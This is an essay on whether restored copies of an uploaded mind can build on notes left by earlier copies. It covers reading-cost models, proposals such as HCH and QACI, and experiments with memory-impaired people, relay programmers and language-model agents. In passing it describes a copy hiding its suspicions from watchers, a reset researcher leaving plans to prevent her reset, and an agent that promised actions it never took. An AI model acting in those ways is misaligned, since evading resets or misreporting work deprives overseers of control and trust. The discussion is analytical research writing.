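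Skills are hard to pass on through records. A copy who has learned the violin can leave fingerings and advice, but her successor still has to practise. The same is true of LoadBear. Running him faster shortens the wait for everyone else, but he still needs just as much practice. Judgement is hard to pass on for a similar reason. A doctor who has looked at 10,000 X-rays can list the signs of a fracture, but she can't write down how much weight she gives each sign in a doubtful case. A programmer who has spent a month working on a large program can leave a map of it, but her successor will still be slower than she was to notice that something is in the wrong place.

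A copy who writes notes for another copy restored from the same snapshot can use private abbreviations and skip the introduction, because she started with the same knowledge as her reader. But by the end of her run, she may have forgotten which things her reader would find obscure.

### Why a copy might distrust a record

A restored copy doesn't remember writing the notes in front of her. Anyone with access to the files could have altered the notes, removed a page or written all of them in her style.

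She might try to protect herself with a password that she memorised before the snapshot and told no one. LoadBear prepared one while he was alive, in case he ever had to recognise a message from himself, but it stopped being secret once his snapshot became public. A private snapshot is only a little safer. Whoever holds it can start a copy, stage an emergency in which she has to use the password, and watch what she types. If she becomes suspicious, they can start another copy who doesn't remember the trick.

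A restored copy is safer relying on records that she can check without knowing who wrote them. She can check a proof line by line and test a program on cases she makes up. A note about a failed attempt is much harder to check, because the obvious way to do so is to repeat the 30-hour attempt. The notes that save her the most time are therefore among the easiest to fake, and even an honest mistake in one could keep every later copy from the right answer.

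If LoadBear suspects that someone has tampered with his library, he assumes he is being watched and hides which items made him suspicious. This is sensible, but it keeps him from openly warning the next copy, since whoever altered the library can presumably read his notes too.

### The cost of reading

Even an honestly written record takes time to read, and it takes longer as the record grows. A simple model shows the effect, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured this in uploads.

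Suppose each copy has *T* hours, and has to spend *ρ* hours reading for every hour of progress that earlier copies have made. If *P<sub>n</sub>* is the total progress after *n* copies, then

*P<sub>n</sub>* = *P*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *T* − *ρP*<sub>*n*−1</sub>

Starting from nothing, this gives

*P<sub>n</sub>* = (*T*/*ρ*)(1 − (1 − *ρ*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

If each copy runs for *T* = 40 hours and reading about an hour's work takes three minutes (*ρ* = 0.05), the first copy has nothing to read and makes 40 hours of progress. The second reads for 2 hours and adds 38. The twentieth reads for about 25 hours and adds about 15, which brings the total to about 513 hours. The total can never pass *T*/*ρ*, or 800 hours, because a copy would need all 40 of her hours to read a record of that size.

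| Copies so far | Total progress | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 5% |
| 5 | 181 hours | 23% |
| 10 | 321 hours | 40% |
| 20 | 513 hours | 64% |
| 45 | 720 hours | 90% |

Copies that distrust the record also spend time checking it, which lowers the ceiling. If checking takes each copy as long as reading, *ρ* doubles to 0.1 and the ceiling falls to 400 hours.

### Raising the ceiling

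The ceiling exists because, in the model, every copy reads about everything in the record. A good summary might halve the reading, which would double the ceiling to 1,600 hours. An index could raise the ceiling far more, because a copy would read only what her task needed. If each doubling of the record then added just two hours of reading, reading would fill a 40-hour life only after 20 doublings, when the record held about a million hours of progress.

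Dividing the work also helps. If a problem splits into ten independent parts, ten lines of copies can each approach the ceiling of 800 hours, for a total of 8,000. In practice the parts would overlap, and some copies would have to read about several of them.

Better tools raise the ceiling only if they reduce the reading needed for a given amount of progress. Suppose a tool doubles the progress a copy makes in each hour of new work, but what used to be an hour's progress still takes three minutes to read about. The ceiling stays at 800 hours, though twenty copies get closer to it, reaching 703 hours with the tool and 513 without it. A program that the next copy can use without studying how it works can raise the ceiling, because it adds progress without adding much to read.

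The last option is to update the snapshot. Suppose one copy absorbs the first 400 hours of progress, and engineers save her as the new starting point. Later copies need to read only about what came afterwards, so the ceiling rises to 1,200 hours. Repeating this would remove the limit on reading, but the copies would grow older with each new snapshot and inherit any change in the saved copy's values.

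None of the first three is self-modification, because the same mind wakes up each time. An index could help a copy design a better index, but this would improve only her library. Updating the snapshot preserves what a copy has learned, but learning isn't self-modification in the sense used here either. The process becomes recursive self-improvement if the copies use the record to work out an edit to the snapshot itself, and the edited mind is better at finding the next edit. A copy could leave complete instructions for such an edit, but her successors would gain from them only if somebody were allowed to change *S*.

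### Spurs and resets

In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson predicts that most uploads would be "spurs", worker copies who last a few hours and then end or retire. *Book Review* describes one way to organise this. A main copy spends every day on holiday, and each morning her employer makes a thousand duplicates of her, who work for a day and then stop. All of them remember a life of constant leisure. These spurs don't quite fit the strict case, because the main copy keeps living and each morning's duplicates come from a new snapshot.

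According to research Hanson cites, mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent a minute during work and recovers by about 1 per cent a minute during rest, so people need breaks for roughly a tenth of the working day. He therefore expects many spurs to last about an hour. Replacing a tired worker with a fresh copy saves the break time, about six minutes an hour. If the fresh copy needs longer than that to catch up, the employer does better to let the tired one rest. Avoiding sleep saves more time, but the same comparison applies. For work that accumulates from one copy to the next, an hour-long life with *ρ* = 0.05 has a ceiling of only 20 hours.

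In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests a method for jobs that need more preparation than a fresh copy can manage before she tires. She learns the material once, engineers save a new snapshot of her, and copies of that snapshot each do a short piece of the job. He thinks that keeping only workers at their peak might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of them.

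He also describes using resets to keep people loyal. Engineers would test one saved state exhaustively, staging situations to see how it behaved, and then fill a police force or a civil service with copies of it. Each copy would work for a short period and consent to deletion before experience could change its values.

But restoring a copy to an earlier state doesn't erase the records left by previous copies. If an early copy writes down a persuasive argument for disobeying her employer, every later copy will start out loyal, read it and perhaps be persuaded again. A harmless-looking change of emphasis could also build up as each copy starts from the last one's conclusions. Shulman's plan for weapons-treaty inspections avoids this by letting copies pass on almost nothing. Each side's copies would work in joint teams and regularly return to a saved state so that they couldn't carry military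 secrets home. Their messages would be short and public to prevent the use of codes. These restrictions would make the inspectors easy to trust, but would also keep them from learning much from one another.

The conflict is sharper when the copies are supposed to do research. People worried about AI risk have discussed uploading a scientist who is both brilliant and exceptionally ethical, running her at enormous speed to work on making the world safe, and resetting her every subjective hour. She could pass on only a virtual book or library. An hour is probably too short for her values to change much, but by the model above it is also too short for much progress. Resetting her after a 40-hour working week would restore the 800-hour ceiling, but it would also give her more time to decide that she objected to being reset and to leave plans for preventing it. Some people in these discussions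 regarded the resets as mass murder.

A ruler could also impose resets on people who never agreed to them. Cold Takes describes a digital community whose founder builds in software that returns everyone to an earlier state if the leaders or the dominant religion change. The author finds this disturbing because it could make authoritarian rule last indefinitely. Residents of such a community could learn of an earlier revolution only from a record that the software failed to erase.

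### "Lena" and *Permutation City*

qntm's story "Lena" (2021) examines what restarting would be like for the copies. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain, made in 2031. Decades later, people are still starting millions of copies of the same man and putting them to work. Each copy wakes believing he is a pioneer. The only record he gets is one his employers wrote to manage him. They tell him the year is 2033, because he cooperates better if he thinks uploading is still new.

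The story also shows an old snapshot losing value. Language and technology change, so copies started later have more to catch up on before they are useful. In the reading model, this adds catch-up time that grows every year, even if nobody makes progress on the task. If catching up took one hour for each year since the scan, a copy with a 40-hour life would have no time left for work after 40 years.

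One reader in the online discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)* points out that the operators could save themselves trouble by securing the man's cooperation once and then saving a new snapshot, which is much like Shulman's method of preparing workers. The reader takes the story's omission of this step as a sign that it is a parable about slavery and labour rights, and adds that qntm later published a post titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". The story is poor evidence about how people would engineer uploads, but its point about who controls the record doesn't depend on the engineering.

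Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) opens with an upload who wakes and tries to shut himself down, as earlier copies of the same man had done. Their choice was evidence about what it was like to be one of them, and the man they were copied from responded by disabling the shutdown option for the next copy. A copy who had only her employer's record might never learn that all her predecessors had asked to stop.

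In a later experiment in the novel, the upload counts aloud while his original computes the upload's successive mental states at longer and longer intervals, and then out of order. The upload notices no difference. If Egan is right, a restored copy couldn't tell from her own experience how fast she was running or how many copies had come before her. She would have to rely on clocks and records, which someone else could alter.

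### Using copies to define what people want

Several proposals in AI safety use the restored-copy idea as a definition, without requiring anyone to run the copies. They belong to an approach called indirect normativity, a term from Bostrom. Pablo, in *Indirect normativity*, describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, so that nobody has to write the values down. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, this becomes a utility function:

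*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge world *w* to be, after ideal reflection

The AI would then choose the action with the highest expected *U*. This leaves open what ideal reflection is.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define an AI's goal precisely. He imagines a mathematical description of a particular person's mind, in a simulated room with an extremely powerful computer. She thinks for as long as she needs and then outputs a utility function, which the AI adopts. The AI only has to make good guesses about how the simulation would end, not run it. The person could also use the computer to run copies of herself from her starting state, so a fresh copy could review the conclusions of one who had been thinking for centuries. Christiano claims that this was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible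 results, but he doesn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. One worry is that the person in the room might try to predict the AI, which would give the AI a way to influence the goal she chose for it.

#### A person consulting herself

Christiano later proposed a more structured version called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a limited time, perhaps an hour, to answer a question. She can put smaller questions to copies of herself, who start from the same state, have the same time, and can consult further copies. The definition can be built up in steps:

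- HCH<sub>0</sub> is the person answering alone.
- HCH<sub>*n*</sub> is the person answering with the help of HCH<sub>*n*−1</sub>.

HCH itself has no limit on *n*. Christiano uses it as an ideal for AI systems to approximate. If each copy asks ten questions, five levels of consultation below the first person involve 111,110 copies.

The records here form a tree. A copy reads only the question she received and the answers to her own questions, so a larger tree doesn't give her more to read. If she has an hour, reading ten answers at three minutes each leaves her half an hour to think, whether ten copies or 100,000 contributed to them. To check a 300-page proof, the first copy could ask others to check a chapter each, and they could ask others to check a page each. This method will find a mistake that is visible on page 212 alone, but it may miss one that shows up only when somebody remembers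 a definition from page 9 while reading page 212, unless a copy thinks to ask for that comparison.

#### Leake's interval

QACI, which the AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake proposed, stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". It is the closest of these proposals to the strict case, although it doesn't need an upload:

1. A person saves a large file of random data, which marks where a question would go.
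2. She works for a fixed interval, such as a day, and saves an answer file.
3. The AI's goal refers to what the answer file would have contained if the first file had contained a particular question.
4. That hypothetical answer can become the question for another hypothetical run of the same day, and so on, until one version of her produces a final goal.

Every version of her starts from the same morning, and only the file differs, as in *R<sub>n</sub>* = *F*(*S*, *R*<sub>*n*−1</sub>). In the actual run the file contains meaningless noise, so if she finds readable text, she can conclude that she is in a hypothetical run. Early versions could use their day to design indexes, tests and a division of labour for the later ones.

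The AI would need a mathematical way to identify the two files within a model of the world and to work out what would have happened if one had been different. A mistake in either step could give it answers from someone slightly different from the intended person. Even if it got both right, the quality of the final goal would be limited by what could be achieved in a long series of single days.

### Can short-lived copies do everything a long-lived one could?

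HCH and QACI depend on the answer being yes, or nearly yes. In principle there is a strong argument for yes, because any computation consists of small steps, each of which reads a few symbols, follows a rule and writes a few more. A copy with an hour to live can carry out one step and leave a note of where she stopped, so a long enough series of copies, with enough paper, can compute anything a computer can.

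If the long-lived person is herself an upload, the copies could simulate her by hand, updating one neuron at a time until they reached the conclusion she would have reached after ten years. If each update took a minute, a copy with 40 hours could update 2,400 neurons. It would therefore take about 36 million copies to move a brain of 86 billion neurons forward by one step, which might represent a thousandth of a second.

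This shows that the claim is true in a sense that has little practical use. It also raises a safety problem. In Searle's thought experiment, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Yudkowsky used it against Christiano's proposals in 2018, arguing that the man's taste in food wouldn't affect what the room ordered from a restaurant. If the copies only follow rules, their good character may have just as little effect on the result. The proposals need copies who understand the problem well enough for their values to affect the answer, and simulating neurons by hand doesn't give them that understanding.

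The more useful question is whether a reasonable number of copies could do the work by thinking. Defenders can argue that even a long-lived researcher uses only a few ideas at any moment, and that notes could supply those. But a researcher often succeeds because something she learned years ago comes to mind without her looking for it, and a copy can't search the notes for a connection it doesn't suspect.

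Large numbers of copies could partly substitute for one person's memory. With 10,000 notes, there are about 50 million pairs, and if a copy can judge in a minute whether two notes are worth combining, about 21,000 copies working 40 hours each could go through all of them. Checking every set of three notes at the same rate would take about 70 million copies. The number of copies needed rises steeply with the number of notes an insight requires.

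Some learning also can't be divided among copies. If a problem needs a branch of mathematics that takes two years to learn, a copy with 40 hours will never start work on it, however well her predecessors write. They might find a route that avoids the subject, or turn it into rules that she can apply without understanding why they work, but then her judgement contributes less. The direct solution is to let one copy study for two years and then take a new snapshot of her. Her employers would then have to trust a mind that had lived for two years since they last tested it, which is what the resets were meant to avoid.

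## Experiments with workers who start afresh and read notes

No one has restored a person from a snapshot, so claims about how much notes would help such a person remain untested. But some people cannot form lasting memories and rely on notes instead, and researchers have run experiments in which each worker starts with only what earlier workers left behind. Language-model agents come closest to restored copies, because every session starts from the same parameters.

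| Worker | Same mind each time? | What she keeps without the record | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored copy | Yes, in exactly the same state | Everything up to the snapshot | Whatever earlier copies left |
| Person with severe amnesia | Yes, but older | Much of what she knew before, and some new habits | A diary, a notebook or reminders |
| Builder or player in a chain | No | Her own general experience | Finished objects, or a written message |
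| Programmer in a relay | No | Her own skill | Unfinished code and notes |
| Language-model agent | Yes, with the same parameters | Everything from training | Files of lessons and instructions |

### Living by notes

The British musician Clive Wearing lost the ability to form lasting memories after a brain infection in 1985. He wrote repeatedly in his diary that he had just woken up for the first time. He disowned earlier entries that made the same claim, although they were in his own handwriting. He did not suspect forgery, but the entries contradicted his certainty that he had not been conscious until that moment.

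A restored copy would not remember writing her notes either, but she would have less trouble accepting them, because she would have known before the snapshot that she might wake to find notes from copies whose lives she could not remember. Her memory would also work normally throughout her run, whereas Wearing had to make sense of his situation again every few moments.

People with milder memory problems can benefit from records, especially ones that reach them at the right time. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia* describes a randomised controlled trial in which NeuroPage, a service that sends reminders to a pager, significantly reduced failures of memory and planning. The participants had brain injuries, and only a few had dementia.

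In *Google Calendar*, Baldwin and Powell (2014) studied a 43-year-old man with severe memory problems after a head injury. For six weeks, they tracked six things he tended to forget. For the next six weeks, they sent text alerts about three of them to his phone. He forgot all three less often, while two of the three without alerts did not change, so the alerts probably caused most of the improvement. He was very unwilling to use any memory aid at first, and the researchers had to explore his beliefs about them and plan one with him.

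A notebook is harder to use than an alert because its owner has to remember to open it. *Memory rehabilitation* describes a 19-year-old with severe memory loss who needed six months of intensive training to use a notebook. The patient learned what each section was for, practised writing in it, and then used it in everyday life. A restored copy could not build up such a habit over many runs because she would lose it at every restart, so she would need to have it before engineers took the snapshot.

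These aids helped people do things they already meant to do, but that does not show whether a record can make each worker better than the last. The evidence on that question comes from studies of groups.

### Chains of builders and players

In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) had people make paper planes in chains of ten. Each person watched earlier builders for five minutes and then had five minutes to fold a plane that would fly as far as possible. A new person joined every two and a half minutes, so usually two people were building while two watched, and they could talk to each other. The finished planes stayed on display, and the experimenter wrote each plane's flight distance beside it.

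Across ten chains, the first builders' planes flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth builders' planes flew 7.1 metres. Ten more chains built towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay, and the average height rose from 34 centimetres for the first builders to 53 centimetres for the tenth. The evidence from the towers is weaker because heights varied so much that the difference between the first and tenth towers only just passed a lenient statistical test. The upward trend over all ten positions was still clear.

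A finished paper plane makes a good record because a builder can copy its folds without knowing why it flies well. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* points out that this makes the task unusually easy to pass on, and that most people have made paper planes before. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a chain of builders can improve a design without understanding it, as long as they copy the successful versions. Caldwell and Millen's builders could identify these from the displayed flight distances. The closest equivalent a restored copy of a software mind could leave would be a working program with its test results.

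Having more people to learn from did not clearly help. Caldwell and Millen found that builders who met more of the other builders did no better. *Trade-offs* reports that improvement is more likely in larger or partly connected groups, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, another paper-plane experiment, reached the opposite conclusion about size. Later planes from different chains resembled each other more than early ones did. The chains were probably converging on the same few good designs, and if so, the builders would soon have had little left to discover.

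These builders could watch and question their predecessors, which a restored copy could not do. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* contrasts such overlapping groups with one-way chains, in which the generations never meet and information passes only forwards. Restored copies would form a one-way chain.

Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, put eighty people in ten chains of eight, where each player could pass only a written message to the next. The players played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives in each, without being told the rules. After each game, a player could edit the message she had received and send it on, and she earned a bonus if the next player did well.

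The first players completed almost 20 levels over the ten games, and each later generation completed about one and a half more than the one before. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average lone player, in roughly the same number of lives. Eight strangers with two lives each therefore learned about as much as one person with sixteen, even though each of the eight had to start again from the first level.

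The handovers worked so well because the lessons were short. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, which takes less than a minute to read, and contained advice such as not pushing a block into a corner. Players could not pass on their skill with the keyboard, and in some chains one person finished a game but the next could not get past the first level. But players who did badly changed the message less, so its advice still reached the following player, who could sometimes complete the whole game. Restored copies would all start equally skilled, so they should have fewer of these setbacks.

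The edits may have become slightly smaller over the generations, which would suggest that the messages were nearly complete, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance. The games also limited how far players could improve, because a player who had finished a game had no levels left to win.

### Handing over an unfinished program

A half-written program is much harder to pass on than advice about a game. Ought was a research organisation that wanted to know whether people could solve hard problems in small, separate pieces. Its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) reports on trials in which volunteers worked on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each programmer had ten minutes to work on a puzzle before handing over the code and a shared document of notes. The 98 people who signed up spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts on 40 problems, and solved four of the problems.

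The success rate was low partly because the problems received so few turns. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The average problem received only seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 received fewer than five turns. The players' answer to one unsolved problem was wrong by only a hundred-millionth. The experiment had no controlled comparison with people working alone, and Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

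The longest chain failed even though its 41 players spent almost seven hours in total on one problem. The probable cause was a mistake in one line of code that survived to the last player. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was difficult in ten minutes. Ought notes that players could not be confident in code from strangers. Restored copies would know who had written the code they inherited, but they would share the author's blind spots.

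Long notes were another obstacle. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Evans's article, one player recalls opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes took her whole ten minutes, which is the ceiling in the reading-cost model. She made the most progress when someone had left a small job that required no knowledge of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

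Notes can also do harm by discouraging experiments. The same discussion mentions a study in which people passed on their theories of how a tool worked. These theories could make the next person perform worse, perhaps because she stopped trying things out too soon. A restored copy might be especially prone to this, since she would find her predecessor's reasoning natural.

The relay players found some remedies. They spent part of their turn simplifying the notes for the next person, wrote tests for parts of the program, and kept a list of next steps. Some also labelled passages so that later players could tell what to skip. But Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to learn to do this well, because helping the group meant giving up some of their own progress. A restored copy would be on her first attempt every time, so she would need to practise before the snapshot was taken.

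Ought also had people break questions into a tree of smaller ones, as in HCH. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, and in one-hour sessions the groups finished only a few of them. Ought thought that practice and more time would make the method reliable for such questions, and that limiting how much text each person could read and write would be better than limiting their time.

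For the same project, Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built software that stores a person's steps and repeats them automatically when the same situation comes up, so no one has to read them. He worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and the software could then evaluate any other expression without help, because a few fixed rules cover every case. Solving a mathematical puzzle also requires noticing which approach might work, and the software could not store that.

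### Agents that always start from the same parameters

If an agent's model never changes, lasting improvement has to come from the software and files around it. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such files can help. In its main experiment, an agent serves a shop's simulated customers, and a task counts as solved only if the shop's database ends up correct.

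The agent has two kinds of record. One is a library of lessons drawn from earlier failures, such as looking up the right replacement before exchanging an item. The other is a checklist for the current task. A goal on the checklist counts as done only when the shop's system confirms it, whatever the agent claims. The experiment compared several arrangements on the same 114 tasks:

| What the agent had | Tasks solved |
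|---|---|
| Neither record | 58.1% |
| Lessons only | 60.1% |
| The whole library in view at every step, with the agent deciding when to use it | 65.6% |
| Checklist only | 82.0% |
| Checklist, with each lesson appearing when it applied | 83.6% |

The lessons made little difference. They added 2 points on their own and 1.5 on top of the checklist, and chance could explain both gains. Agents already looked up most of the information they needed, but often failed to act on it. In attempts that required changes to the database, the agent without records made none of the required changes 42 per cent of the time. With both records, this fell to 16 per cent. In one conversation, a customer asked to return three items and exchange an e-reader, and the agent without records promised to take care of both requests but didn't carry out either.

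An agent fills in the checklist afresh for each task, but the checklist's design carries over lessons from failures in earlier sessions. The version that Yu and colleagues started with brought no measurable gain.

The agent did much worse with the whole library of lessons in view than with a checklist and no lessons. It also used about 46 per cent more text for each task solved than when it was shown one lesson at a time. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked a signal for when a lesson applied. Forgetful people get such a signal from pagers and phone alerts, but not from a notebook.

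#### How the notes improved, and where they stopped

A separate editing agent, rather than the agents themselves, wrote these notes. It read the logs of failed tasks, decided which part of the memory was at fault, and changed that part. To find out what the logs need to contain, Yu and colleagues damaged one of three parts of the memory and asked an AI judge to say which. The judge was right 13 per cent of the time when it saw only the final result, 37 per cent when it saw the transcript, and 65 per cent when the log also showed the state of the checklist and which lessons had appeared. Always giving the same answer would have scored 33 per cent. A restored copy who wanted her successors to learn from her mistakes should therefore record what information she was shown as well as what she did.

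The next table follows three runs of the editing process. The scores come from 86 tasks that the editing agent never saw.

| Run | Starting memory | After one round | After two rounds | Last version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| B | 54.1% | 64.5% | 64.8% | 57.9% |
| C | 54.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 63.4% |

All three runs improved quickly, but none kept improving after the second round. Some of the later differences may be due to chance, because repeated tests of the same memory can differ by about seven points. Run B's score fell because the mechanism for bringing up the notes had stopped working, and the agent did not use them in any of the 86 tasks.

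Eight accepted edits added 51 lessons to the library, revised two and removed none, and 17 pairs of lessons were nearly identical. When Yu and colleagues removed some lessons from one version, its score hardly changed.

They may also have rejected some good notes, because an edit had to pass a trial on 10 to 14 tasks, too few to distinguish a useful edit from a useless one. In a further run, they kept any edit that repaired the original fault, even if it failed this trial. All three resulting versions scored at least 14 points above the starting memory.

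#### Other readers and other tasks

The notes also helped models whose mistakes had not been used to write them. With notes based on a mid-sized model's mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 58 to 76 per cent on the shop tasks and Claude Opus 5 from 72 to 88 per cent. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained about 5 points, which could be chance. Similarly, an upload who replaced her snapshot with an improved one might still benefit from her old library of notes.

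The notes helped only when tasks had something in common. On Terminal-Bench, a set of unrelated tasks at a computer's command line, thirteen runs of the editing process produced no edit that passed the trial. Yu and colleagues instead let the agent try the same task up to four times, with notes on its failed attempts. Of these experiments, this one is the most like a restored copy facing her predecessor's problem again.

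In theory, a warning about a failed attempt is among the most valuable things one copy can leave another. With such warnings, the mid-sized model's success rate in this experiment rose only from 46.1 to 48.9 per cent, too little to rule out chance. But the editing agent had to guess what had gone wrong, because it saw the log of the attempt and learned that it had failed, but didn't see the tests or the correct answer. A copy who had found out why her approach failed could leave a much better warning.

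### Did the notes make anyone better at improving?

Records could start a self-reinforcing process only if later workers became better at finding improvements, as well as inheriting more of them. One sign of this would be gains that grow from round to round. In Yu and colleagues' run A, the gains shrank from 9 to 3 to 0 points, and in run C they shrank from 10 to 7 points before the score fell. The chains of game players learned along much the same curves as people playing alone, so reading messages did not make them unusually fast learners.

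The agents had little chance to do better, because their model, the editing agent and the test for new edits all stayed the same. The editing agent could not use what it learned about editing in one round to change how it worked in the next. The relay programmers left each other advice about how to work, and at least one document included a suggestion that some players spend their whole turn organising the notes. But nobody compared chains with and without such advice.

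The best evidence so far comes from the hyperagents. Some of them kept notes between rounds while their procedure for proposing changes improved, but they were also changing their own programs, so nobody knows how much the notes contributed.

A more direct test would compare Yu and colleagues' editing agent with and without its own notes from earlier rounds. One of their results suggests that the notes might help only a little. When they rebuilt the agent from scratch on different software and gave it the same 16 training tasks, it arrived at much the same repairs and gained about as much. They conclude that what the process learns depends on the failures available to study rather than on which agent studies them. If they are right, notes that made the editor more skilful would achieve little unless they also led it to new failures.
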